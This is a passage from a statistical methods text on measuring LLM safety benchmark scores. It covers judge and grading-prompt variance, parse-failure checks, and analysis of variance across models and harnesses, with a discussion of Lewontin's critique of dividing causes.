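Open-ended responses usually need a judge, and the choice of judge can affect the score more than anything else in the test. Messing studied this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Four models answered 36 prompts, which left 141 responses after three were excluded. Three judges graded every response under five wordings of the grading prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Differences between responses in the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%, the interaction of response and judge for 16.7%, and the interaction of grading-prompt wording and judge for 12.4%. The wording of the grading prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

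These shares describe how far the average would move if someone repeated the test with other judges, items and wordings. Chance plays a much larger part in single verdicts, but it mostly averages out over 141 items. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the judges disagreed mostly on a few borderline cases, such as refusals that one judge found adequate and another did not.

A judge that is equally strict in every cell has little effect on a comparison, because it shifts all the scores by a similar amount. It biases the comparison when its strictness depends on the model or the configuration. Messing's calculation has no term for an interaction between the judge and the model under test, so we can't use the 43.8% to estimate how far a comparison of models would shift.

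Other studies suggest that judges do react to style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that small changes, such as to a response's style, raised the share of harmful responses that judges passed as safe by up to 24 percentage points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models and found that biases, including sensitivity to apologetic wording, can distort their verdicts on which of two sources is safer. If the bank's system prompt asks for a warm and apologetic tone, the assistant's safety score may change even if what it does for customers stays the same.

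The judge's instructions also matter. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded every response under 12 prompts that defined harm the same way. The prompts differed in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

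The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on which of 12 prompts it was given. Wording alone produced most of this 24.2-point range. The rate was 13.3% with a claim-by-claim prompt that called the judge "an expert in AI safety assessment", and 33.3% with another claim-by-claim prompt, meant to be equivalent, that called it "a seasoned content safety specialist". GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across the 12 prompts. The gap between the two models was therefore about 10 points with one prompt and 32 with another, although the judge scored the same set of responses each time.

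Most of the variation came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so a benchmark without such cases might be much more stable. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which wording is right. The judge's output was also unreadable in 4.6% of cases. A check in the appendix suggests that this made little difference, but the check is only limited evidence because its figures don't match the main results (GLM-5 has a swing of 6.4 points in the check and 18.6 in the main table).

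These results can be reconciled with Messing's finding that prompt wording hardly matters, because his figure of less than 0.5% covers only the part of the wording effect that all judges share. The part that differs from judge to judge is in the 12.4% for prompt and judge together, and an evaluator with one judge is exposed to both parts. Zhang also reports the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 results, which will look more dramatic than a share of variance.

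In a second experiment by Zhang, GLM-5, as a judge, called 14.2% of responses harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. However, GLM-5 graded only with the third wording of each prompt, which also gave the highest average rates when Sonnet used it. GLM-5's higher rate could therefore come from either the judge or the wording, and the experiment's design can't separate the two.

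A judge's scores can also vary by chance. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) reports that the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. Some borderline items flipped between pass and fail in up to about half of 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline items still varied.

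Replacing the judge with a simple rule can be worse. An earlier version of Gringras's study used key phrases to decide whether a model had refused, and this rule tended to classify long agent reasoning as partial compliance. It counted 39.3% of 407 internal harness calls as leaking information, but when a judge regraded the same calls, the figure was 4.4%. The key-phrase rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings he checked.

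### Checks to run first

Evaluators can catch most of these errors before calculating any variance, and they should start with the easiest check, which is reading the raw text. For a sample of items in each cell, they should put the exact prompt, the full response and the score side by side, and compare the same items across configurations. If a harness makes several calls, they should read the input to each one. They can then use a text search to count how many calls included the answer options or the safety instructions. They should read the most samples from cells with unusual scores, even when those scores fit what they expected.

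The next check is to compare parse failures (responses in which the software finds no valid answer) by cell. In Gringras's multiple-choice data, Opus 4.6 had 0.3% of these in direct calls and 5.7% under map-reduce. If failures count as unsafe, map-reduce lowers its score by 14.7 points; if the analysis leaves them out, the loss is 10.7 points. For Gemini 3 Pro under ReAct, leaving failures out turns a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 0.6. Gemini's failures were also more common through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, than through Google's own services (3.0% against 0.6%), so the cause may be outside both the model and the harness.

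Neither way of counting failures is always right. Treating a failure as unsafe confuses bad formatting with bad conduct, although an operator whose software depends on readable output may care about both. Leaving failures out means the two configurations are no longer scored on the same items. It is best to report both results and to distrust any effect smaller than the difference in failure rates. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning need particular care. In Li and colleagues' grid, the software could read an average of 88% of responses to such prompts on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hateful text, and only 48% in the worst cell. With the other templates, the average was at least 98%.

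Skipping this check can badly distort a variance calculation. Messing wrote five prompts for MMLU. One didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were incomplete. He excluded that prompt, and differences among the other four accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If he had kept it and scored the incomplete responses as wrong, the share would have been 70%.

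If the test needs judges, the evaluator should use several, with the same judges and wordings in every cell. Removing traces of the model and harness before grading, as Gringras did, also helps. The evaluator should then calculate the difference between configurations separately for each judge. If one judge scores the office agent 15 points below plain chat and another scores it 14 points below, it hardly matters that the second is stricter overall. If the judges disagree about the difference, the evaluator doesn't yet have a result. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the cost. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, so people should label a sample of the responses, especially those on which the judges disagree.

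The last check is a control test that is unrelated to safety but uses the same format and scoring code. If the control score falls along with the safety score, the likely cause is the test or a general loss of ability. None of the three harnesses significantly lowered any model's score on Gringras's 500 factual questions about AI, which makes a general breakdown of the software less likely. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because under map-reduce 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong, and the switches nearly cancelled out. The questions also have only two options, and a worker can answer some of them, such as whether the model uses self-attention, without seeing either option. A control for lost options needs questions that are hard to answer without them, such as some in MMLU.

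## Calculating how much of the variation each factor explains

Once the scores in a grid are trustworthy, analysis of variance can divide their variation among the factors using only arithmetic. The method takes the difference between each score and the overall average, squares the differences so that positive and negative ones can't cancel, adds them up, and assigns part of the total to each factor.

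### Sums of squares

The calculation starts from the same equation as the design of the grid:

score = μ + α_m + β_c + γ_mc + ε

As before, the main effects α_m and β_c are distances from the overall average μ, and the interaction γ_mc is the part of a cell's average that the main effects don't predict. The last term, ε, is the distance between a single run and its cell's average.

To get a factor's sum of squares, we square its effect for every score in the grid and add up the results. In the invented two-by-two table, Model A's effect was −1 and Model B's was +1, and each applies to two cells, so the model's sum of squares is 4 × 1² = 4. The configuration's is 4 × 9² = 324. Each score differs from the main-effects prediction by 6 points, so the interaction's sum of squares is 4 × 6² = 144. The three add up to 472, which is also the sum of the squared distances of the four scores from their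 average of 76 (14² + 16² + 4² + 2²). A factor's variance share is its sum of squares divided by this total, which gives 0.8% for the model, 68.6% for the configuration and 30.5% for the interaction.

The parts always add up to the total in a balanced grid, meaning one with the same number of runs in every cell. Squaring α_m + β_c + γ_mc + ε produces four squares and some cross terms, such as 2α_mβ_c. Over the whole grid, the products α_mβ_c add up to a multiple of (sum of all α) × (sum of all β). Both of those sums are zero, because the effects are distances from an average. The other cross terms vanish for the same reason, since the interactions add up to zero along every row and column and the chance deviations add up to zero within every cell. With M models, C configurations and R runs per cell, only this remains:

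SS_model = C × R × Σα_m²

SS_configuration = M × R × Σβ_c²

SS_interaction = R × Σγ_mc²

SS_chance = Σε²

SS_total = SS_model + SS_configuration + SS_interaction + SS_chance

### Five models in four harnesses

Gringras reports each model's overall safety rate in direct calls and how much that rate changes under each of three harnesses. Together, these figures give a safety rate for every combination of model and harness. The calculation below is this reference's own and uses his rounded percentages. It counts the direct call as one level of the harness factor and leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because its average doesn't include the sycophancy benchmark.

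| | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 | 66.8 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 68.8 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 | 69.7 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 | 80.5 | +9.2 |
| Average | 73.7 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 71.3 | |
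| Effect | +2.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | −6.1 | | |

Each model appears in four cells and each harness in five. With one more decimal place than the table shows, the sums of squares for the main effects are:

SS_model = 4 × (4.44² + 0.76² + 2.49² + 1.56² + 9.24²) = 456.9

SS_harness = 5 × (2.48² + 2.04² + 1.54² + 6.06²) = 247.0

To measure the interaction, we predict each cell's score from the main effects and subtract the prediction from the actual score. Opus under map-reduce has a predicted score of 71.3 + 9.2 − 6.1 = 74.4 but scores 69.7, which is 4.7 points lower. Llama 4 under map-reduce has a predicted score of 62.7 but scores 67.9, which is 5.2 points higher. The squares of all 20 differences add up to 151.9. The total sum of squares is 855.8, so the model accounts for 53% of the variation, the harness for 29%, and the interaction and chance together for 18%.

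One model, Opus, accounts for three quarters of the model sum of squares, and one harness, map-reduce, accounts for three quarters of the harness sum of squares. The five map-reduce cells also account for 63% of the interaction. A grid without Opus or without map-reduce would give quite different shares.

### Separating the interaction from chance

Each cell has only one score, so the 18% includes both interaction and chance. We can estimate the chance part because each score is an average of 2,466 to 2,617 yes-or-no results. The variance of such an average is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of results. For these cells, it is about 0.8 squared percentage points.

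Only 12 of the 20 interactions can vary freely, because they must add up to zero along every row and column. This number is called the degrees of freedom. Chance should therefore contribute about 12 × 0.8, or roughly 9 of the 151.9, which is about one percentage point of the 18%. This is probably an overestimate, because all the cells share the same items and some of the sampling variation cancels. Nearly all of the 18% is therefore real interaction, unless a fault affected a whole cell, such as a temporary problem at one provider.

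Repeating runs of the same setup directly measures how much results vary by chance. *MedicalHarness* ran each combination of five open models and five harnesses three times on 107 medical tasks in four groups. Averaged over the groups, the model accounts for 57.5% of the variation, the harness for 12.4%, their interaction for 11.9% and run-to-run differences for 18.2%. *MedicalHarness* attributes about a quarter of the variation to the harness and its interaction with the model.

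That figure is somewhat too high, because averaging three runs leaves some chance variation, which inflates the other sums of squares. In the group of clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run differences account for 39.8% of the variation. These differences have 50 degrees of freedom (two for each of 25 pairings), so chance contributes about 0.8 percentage points per degree of freedom. The interaction has 16 degrees of freedom, so chance alone would account for nearly 13 points of its reported 14.1% share. These tasks therefore offer hardly any evidence that some harnesses suit some models better. Applying the same correction to the harness effect and the interaction in all four groups lowers the average from about 24% to about 17%.

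### Variance components

Variance shares describe the scores in one grid, while variance components estimate how much models or harnesses vary in general. The traditional method of estimating the components starts by dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom to get a mean square. It then expresses the expected value of each mean square in terms of the components, sets these expected values equal to the observed mean squares, and solves for the components.

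Lecture notes from Purdue University give the expected values for two random factors. With M models, C harnesses and one score per cell, they are:

expected MS_model = σ²_rest + C × σ²_model

expected MS_harness = σ²_rest + M × σ²_harness

expected MS_rest = σ²_rest

σ²_rest includes both the interaction between model and harness and chance variation. For the five-by-four grid, σ²_model is (114.2 − 12.7)/4 = 25.4 and σ²_harness is (82.3 − 12.7)/5 = 13.9.

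| | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance share | Component | Component as % of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 456.9 | 4 | 114.2 | 53% | 25.4 | 49% |
| Harness | 247.0 | 3 | 82.3 | 29% | 13.9 | 27% |
| Interaction and chance | 151.9 | 12 | 12.7 | 18% | 12.7 | 24% |

Taking the square root of each component converts it back to percentage points. A randomly drawn model would typically differ from the average by about 5.0 points, a harness by 3.7, and a particular pairing by a further 3.6.

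The last column differs from the variance shares for two reasons. First, a model's average over four harnesses depends partly on which four the evaluator chose, so some of the apparent difference between models is interaction. To correct for this, the method subtracts 12.7 for each degree of freedom, which moves 51 from the model's sum of squares and 38 from the harness's to the remainder. This changes the split from 53, 29 and 18% to about 47, 24 and 28%. Second, on average the total sum of squares contains the model's component 16 times, the harness's 15 times and the remainder 19 times. Dividing each adjusted sum of squares by its number gives a split of 49, 27 and 24%.

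The subtraction can also give a negative number, even though a variance can't be negative. In the two-by-two table, the model's mean square is 4 and the interaction's is 144, so the model's estimated component is (4 − 144)/2 = −70. A negative estimate may mean that the true component is close to zero, or that the data are too noisy or contain outliers. According to course notes from the University of South Carolina, the mean-square method is deprecated because of this flaw.

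Gringras had this problem in the first version of his paper, from March 2026. His estimate of the model's variance component was −0.00034, with scores from 0 to 1, and he set it to zero. In the October version, which removes faulty records and leaves out Gemini, the estimate is +0.00069, or 6.9 squared percentage points. This is far below the 25.4 in the grid above, largely because he treats the benchmarks as a random sample too. If a model leads on only some of the four benchmarks, his method counts most of that lead as an interaction between model and benchmark.

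### Missing cells and many factors

Missing cells distort simple averages, as Gemini's missing sycophancy results did. They also stop the cross terms from cancelling, so a factor's sum of squares depends on whether the analysis fits it before or after the others. Gringras uses Type II sums of squares, which measure how much additional variation each main effect explains when added to a regression that already contains the other main effects.

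Uneven numbers of runs are easier to handle. For a single factor with r levels, notes from Purdue University replace the number of runs per level by

n₀ = ((Σn)² − Σn²) / ((r − 1) × Σn)

With 10, 10 and 4 runs of three models, n₀ is 7.5, slightly less than the plain average of 8.

For larger problems, most researchers use a mixed-effects model, which is a regression with both fixed and random factors. It works from individual records, so the grid doesn't have to be complete. Messing fits one with lme4, a package for the programming language R. In the formula, the term (1|item) adds a variance component for items, and (1|item:model) adds one for the interaction of item and model.

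The usual way to estimate the components is restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the values that make the observed data most probable, but it treats the estimated averages as exact, which makes the variance estimates too small. For five scores with an unknown average, it divides the sum of squared distances from the estimated average by 5 instead of 4, so the result is 20% too low. REML corrects for estimating the averages from the same data. In a complete, balanced grid, it gives the same components as the mean squares, provided none of them is negative, so it would return 25.4, 13.9 and 12.7 for the five-by-four grid. REML also works when some combinations are missing. Gringras used it to bring Gemini back into one analysis, which covered 92 of the 96 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

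REML software normally keeps every variance component at zero or above. It would report zero for the component that the mean squares put at −70, and warn of a singular fit. That zero would not mean the models are identical, since in that table they differ by 10 points in one configuration and 14 in the other.

Each added factor brings more interactions. Four factors have 15 terms: four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions, and one four-way interaction. Researchers usually keep the two-way interactions and leave the higher-order ones in the remainder. In Messing's safety data, the three-way interactions he tested were statistically significant but negligible in size.

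Interactions among three or more factors aren't always negligible. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 models to rate school mathematics lessons from transcripts, on seven aspects of teaching and with three types of prompt. They then split up the squared difference between each rating and the class's measured learning gains. The model alone accounted for 7% and the prompt for 2%. The interaction of model, aspect and lesson accounted for 19%, and that of model, prompt and lesson for 14%. Another 24% came from the four-way interaction mixed with chance. If they had stopped at two-way interactions, about 60% of the variation would have been left in one unexplained remainder.

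### Yes-or-no outcomes

The five-by-four grid contains averages, but an evaluator can also analyze individual responses, coded 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Gringras did this for all six models, four harnesses and four benchmarks. The table gives the share of the variation he calculated for each factor in both versions of the paper.

| Source of variation | October 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
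| Benchmark | 15.1% | 19.3% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Model | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Harness × benchmark | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Harness | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Model × harness | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Residual | 77.6% | 74.7% |

The October figures are the ones to use, because the March analysis still included records that Gringras later excluded. Any citation should say which version the figures come from. The October figures add up to 98.6%, because Type II sums of squares leave out variation that overlapping factors share. The March data had no empty cells, and its figures add up to 100%. The October residual includes the interaction of model, harness and benchmark, which would account for about 0.8 percentage points if it had its own row.

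The harness explains 29% of the variation in the five-by-four grid but 0.5% of the variation among individual responses, although both figures come from the same experiment. The shares differ because the grid contains averages. Averaging over about 2,500 responses removes most of the differences between single responses, and averaging over the benchmarks removes the differences between them, but both still count toward the response-level total.

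That total is large compared with the differences between harnesses. Pooled over models, the safety rates are 75.9% for direct calls, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent harness and 68.6% for map-reduce. The variance of these four numbers is 8.6 squared points. A yes-or-no outcome that is safe 74% of the time has a variance of about 0.74 × 0.26, or roughly 1,940 squared points. Dividing 8.6 by 1,940 gives 0.4%, close to the share Gringras reports. A loss of 7 points under one of four harnesses therefore amounts to about half a percent of the variation among single responses.

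Percentages cause another difficulty because they can't go below 0 or above 100. A model that scores 98% can gain at most 2 points from a better harness, while one that scores 60% can gain up to 40. The grid may then show an interaction that comes only from the limits of the scale. Many analysts avoid this by using the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a safe response and has no upper or lower limit.

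Under map-reduce, Opus lost 15.5 points and Llama 4 gained 0.9, a difference that the choice of scale can't explain. In Gringras's main regression, map-reduce multiplies the odds of a safe response by 0.64. If this held for every model's overall rate, Opus would fall from 85.2% to about 79% and Llama 4 from 67.0% to about 57%, so Llama 4 would lose more points even with no interaction on the logit scale. Converting all 20 scores in the grid to logits and repeating the calculation gives shares of 59% for the model, 25% for the harness and 16% for the remainder. The order is the same as before, but changing only the scale moves the shares by up to 6 points.

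Messing made a similar check on MMLU by refitting his model on the logit scale. The share of variation explained by differences between items within a category hardly changed, going from 72.2% to 71.4%, but the share explained by prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

Single responses can also go directly into a mixed-effects model on the logit scale. The model then has no residual variance to measure, because an observed 0 or 1 has no finite logit. This is one reason why shares for such models are harder to define. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, describe estimating the explained variance as a continuing challenge. A common convention treats each outcome as the visible result of a hidden continuous score, whose chance variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. *Generalized linear mixed model approach for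 analyzing water, sanitation, and hygiene facilities*, which studies households in Bangladesh, uses it in this form:

share = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

On the logit scale, the variance components from the five-by-four grid are about 0.08 for the model and 0.03 for the harness, or roughly 2% and 1% of the single-response variance of 3.29. As in Gringras's table, factors that explain most of the variation in a grid of averages explain little of the variation between single responses.

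### Intervals when there are few models or harnesses

Thousands of responses per cell make each score precise, but the grid contains only five models and four harnesses. If both were random draws from normally distributed populations, the 95% interval for the model's component of 25.4 would run from about 7 to 230, and the interval for the harness's component of 13.9 would run from about 3 to 230. These five models differ more than these four harnesses do, but because the intervals overlap almost completely, we can't conclude that the same is true of models and harnesses in general.

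Hardy and Kim had 103,148 ratings but only three types of prompt. They estimate that the prompt explains 2% of the variation, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. The interval for the model's share, based on 16 models, is 2% to 18%. They read the long upper tail for prompts as a sign that prompting is brittle and occasionally causes large errors. But three types of prompt would leave a long tail even if prompts in general had small, steady effects, so the tail could equally well reflect uncertainty from having so few.

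The number of levels needed depends on the purpose. *Fixed or random?*, a study of mixed-effects models with few levels, reports that estimates of a variance component become reasonably stable from about five levels. With fewer levels, the estimates tend to be too close to zero, and most singular fits occur in this range. Even reasonably stable estimates can have intervals as wide as those for the five models above.

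Gringras uses a bootstrap to calculate his interval for how reliably an overall score separates models. He draws five models at random from his five, allowing repeats, recalculates the reliability, and does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which runs from 0 to 0.88. The interval is wide partly because Opus accounts for most of the difference between models, and about a third of the draws don't include it. The interval may still be too narrow, because drawing five models with repeats reduces the variance between them to 80% of its original value on average.

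Having few levels of a random factor does much less harm to estimates of the average effects of fixed factors. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, simulated data with few levels of a random factor and found that the small number had little influence on the estimates for fixed factors. To estimate the average effect of map-reduce, Gringras treats the six models as fixed and resamples the 2,617 items, which gives a loss of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

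## Reading the shares correctly

No study, however many runs it includes, can produce a single figure, such as "70% weights, 30% configuration", that holds for AI models in general. A variance share describes particular models in particular configurations, measured in a particular unit, and it can change enormously even when every underlying score stays the same.

### How the choice of levels changes the shares

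The table below repeats the sum-of-squares calculation on parts of the five-by-four grid, leaving out the map-reduce column, the Opus row or both.

| Scores included | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance | Total sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 53% | 29% | 18% | 856 |
| Without map-reduce | 94% | 0.5% | 5% | 477 |
| Without Opus | 11% | 47% | 42% | 271 |
| Without either | 32% | 5% | 63% | 36 |

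Leaving out map-reduce raises the model's share from 53% to 94%, but the differences between models barely change, with their sum of squares going from 457 to 451. The total falls much more, because nearly all of the harness's sum of squares of 247 came from map-reduce. A factor's share is a fraction of a total that includes every other factor, so an evaluator can raise or lower the share without changing the factor itself.

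Leaving out Opus has the opposite result. The averages of the other four models lie within 4 points of one another, so little variation between models remains, and the harness's share rises from 29% to 47%. But the average loss under map-reduce shrinks from 8.5 points to 6.8, so the larger share doesn't mean that the harness has a stronger effect.

With both left out, the interaction accounts for 63% of the variation, but the total variation is very small. The 12 remaining scores typically lie only 1.7 points from their average, and up to a fifth of the interaction could be due to chance.

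All four rows are valid. An operator who would never use map-reduce can ignore the first and third rows, and one who has already ruled out Opus should start from the third or fourth.

The shares calculated from scores in *Harness-Bench*, which measure success at office and software tasks, are just as sensitive to which models are included. Qwen3.8-27B scores between 58 and 65 in five of the seven harnesses, but 34.3 in Nanobot and 25.9 in Goose. Across all ten models, the model accounts for 51% of the variation between average scores, the harness for 11%, and interaction and chance for 38%. Without Qwen, the shares are 71%, 11% and 17%. Without Gemma-4-31B as well, which averages 57 while the other eight models average 66 to 71, they are 31%, 28% and 41%. Qwen accounted for most of the interaction, and Gemma for most of the remaining differences between models. Published studies of harnesses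 seem to conflict partly because they compare different models and harnesses.

### How the unit changes the shares

In Gringras's data, the harness's share was 29% for the averages in the grid but 0.5% for single responses, because averaging removes other sources of variation. The table below shows how the share changes as these sources are removed one at a time.

| What the analysis compares | Harness share |
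|---|---|
| Single responses, six models | 0.5% |
| Averages for each model, harness and benchmark | about 2% |
| Averages for each model and harness over all benchmarks | about 19% |
| The same averages without Gemini | 29% |

Averaging the responses in each cell raises the harness's share to only about 2%, because the large differences between benchmarks remain. Averaging over the benchmarks as well raises it to about a fifth of the small differences that remain. Leaving out Gemini, whose average moved by less than 3 points in any harness, then raises the share to 29%.

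The 0.5% means that knowing the harness would hardly help predict whether a particular response is safe, because the item matters far more. The 29% is the share of the variation in overall scores that is associated with the harness. This second figure is usually more relevant to an operator comparing products, though an average over four benchmarks may not match the product's mix of requests.

Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, described the same puzzle in baseball. Differences in skill between major-league batters explain surprisingly little of the variation in the result of a single at bat (one batter's turn), even though fans know that skill matters. If batters succeed 27% of the time on average and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, skill explains 0.3% of the variation between single at bats but 61% of the variation between averages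 over 500 at bats. The share grows because skill affects every at bat, while luck mostly cancels out over a season. Small, consistent effects can add up in the same way for a deployed assistant, which may handle more than 500 requests in an hour.

Shares are especially small when the outcome is rare, as serious safety failures usually are. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a page from a statistics textbook, gives an example in which aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack roughly in half but explained only 0.11% of the variance. Suppose a new harness doubles the rate at which the bank's assistant changes addresses without verification, from 1% to 2%. In a test with equal numbers of runs in the old and new harness, the choice of harness would explain only 0.17% of the variance between responses, but in a million address changes the new harness would cause 10,000 more failures.

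### Large effects behind a small average

Large effects in opposite directions can cancel within a main effect. The harness's main effect accounts for only 0.5% of the variation between the responses in Gringras's study, yet DeepSeek V3.2 scores 47.5 points higher on TruthfulQA with its best harness than with its worst. Part of this gap arises because map-reduce drops answer options, so it probably exaggerates what a customer would experience. Still, no one could have inferred from the 0.5% that such a combination existed.

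Much of the cancelling happens because a harness can lower scores on one benchmark and raise them on another. Averaged over the models, map-reduce lowers the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points but raises the score on refusing the right requests by about 8. The interaction of harness and benchmark therefore accounts for about three times as much variation as the harness alone.

Effects can cancel even within one benchmark. The two-agent harness, which includes a critic, lowers overall safety by only 0.8 points. But on the bias benchmark, it lowers accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contains the answer, and raises it from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the right answer is "unknown". In a separate experiment, Gringras found that aggressive instructions to check for bias pushed models toward "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. The 17-point loss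 would matter to a bank whose assistant has to answer from customer records.

Two models can also have very different shares even when harnesses affect them about equally. On each benchmark, Gringras measured the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses. The gap averaged 17.3 points for Mistral Large 2 and 16.2 for Opus 4.6. But the harness explains 0.2% of the variation in Mistral's responses and 2.5% in Opus's, because Mistral's gains and losses on different benchmarks mostly cancel in its overall score.

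For these reasons, a share should always come with an effect in percentage points. Gringras also reports the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine, which here means the number of items per additional unsafe response. For map-reduce, it is about 14 (1/0.073) across all four benchmarks and 5 on TruthfulQA.

### Lewontin's argument against dividing causes

Geneticists argued over the same kind of percentage decades ago. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a population, that is associated with genetic differences. A trait with a heritability of 100% can still change completely with a simple change of environment, as the geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). Otherwise, he wrote, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. He was rejecting as a fallacy some researchers'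 argument that a high heritability of IQ scores was evidence that changing people's environment would achieve little.

His argument starts with a single outcome, such as a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, comparing the volumes of brick and mortar would be absurd. Similarly, a system prompt works only through a model that has learned to follow instructions, so we can't attribute a percentage of a single response to the prompt.

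Analysis of variance avoids the absurdity by dividing up differences between outcomes. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with another, almost without anyone noticing. The answer to the new question is only local, because it depends on which genotypes and environments a population contains and how common each is.

In the two-by-two example, plain chat and the office agent were equally common, and the shares were 0.8% for the model, 68.6% for the configuration and 30.5% for the interaction. If 95% of all use is plain chat and we weight the scores accordingly, the shares become 47%, 37% and 16%, even though the models and configurations are the same.

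Lewontin also warns against assuming that removing a source of variation removes its share of the total. In the five-by-four grid, the variance of the 20 scores is 42.8 squared points, and the model accounts for 53% of it. The variance would rise to 46.0 if everyone used DeepSeek, because that model reacts so strongly to map-reduce, but would fall to 2.1 if everyone used Llama 4. Subtracting the model's share leaves about 20, which is the average of the five single-model variances but isn't close to any of them.

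Lewontin argues that we need the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each genotype in each environment. If the genotypes differ by the same amount in every environment, the effects of genotype and environment are additive, and analysis of variance can recover the real relationships. For language models, additivity would mean that a safer model is safer by the same number of points in every configuration. The percentages would still depend on which models and configurations were tested, but the differences in points would not.

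A small interaction is weak evidence of additivity, because a study that covers a narrow range of environments will usually underestimate the interaction. Lewontin plotted the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, and many of the lines for different genotypes crossed. An evaluator who had tried only the direct call, ReAct and the two-agent harness from Gringras's grid would have found an interaction of 5%, including chance variation, and might have assumed that model scores carry over to other harnesses. Adding map-reduce would have shown DeepSeek and Opus losing about 15 points.

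Lewontin concluded that human geneticists should give up "the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

### The case for local causes

Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, agrees that heritability is local but argues that it can still be causal. He uses a common philosophical account in which one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else at that moment, can change the second. In a population with three genotypes, none of which affects the risk of skin cancer, genetic differences do not influence that risk. If a genotype that raises the risk replaces one of the three, genetic differences now influence the risk. Both statements are true causal claims about the population they describe. Bourrat argues that if being local disqualified a causal claim, we would also have to discard most causal claims in biology and the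 social sciences.

By the same reasoning, the harness hardly affects overall safety among three of Gringras's configurations but matters a good deal among all four, so any report of either result should list the configurations compared.

In *Building causal knowledge in behavior genetics*, Madole and Harden (2023) defend average effects by comparing them with the results of randomized trials. In the 1960s, researchers in Michigan randomly assigned disadvantaged children to an intensive preschool program or no preschool. By age 40, those who had attended had over 50% fewer arrests. Yet of the six participants with the most criminal charges, three had been in the program. The effect varied from child to child and depended on other causes in their lives, and the trial didn't show how preschool produced it. Madole and Harden still regard the average effect as causal and useful, because it identifies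 something policymakers can change.

The 7.3-point loss under map-reduce has the same limits. Llama 4 did not show it, it depends partly on the multiple-choice format, and Gringras needed further experiments to look for the mechanism. It is still a causal effect of his version of map-reduce on those models and items. A result this local may be better for the bank than a general one, because an operator that uses one harness has little need for an average over all harnesses. Bourrat argues in a commentary on Madole and Harden that local causes are sometimes more useful than generalizable ones.

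Evaluators of language models also have an advantage over geneticists, because they can run identical weights on identical items in every harness. The resulting grid is a norm of reaction for the combinations it contains. Lewontin thought norms of reaction for complex human traits were impossible to measure, since nobody can test the same genotype in several environments. Similarly, the same child can't both attend preschool and stay at home, so a trial has to compare groups and rely on random assignment to make them alike.

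Lynch and Bourrat, in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, trace some disagreements among experts to cases where genes and environments vary together. Weights and harnesses also vary together on leaderboards where developers use their own harnesses. Full crossing, which tests every model with every harness, removes this source of dispute too, provided that each cell contains the model and harness on its label and one run can't influence the next.

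These replies are a better defense of effects measured in points than of percentages. Madole and Harden's case rests on average differences, such as the reduction in arrests, which don't depend on how much else varies in the sample. Northcott, who extends Lewontin's critique, argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring the relative strength of causes. Even Ronald Fisher, who developed the method, warned in 1918 against loose phrases about the "percentage of causation", as Bourrat (2022) notes.

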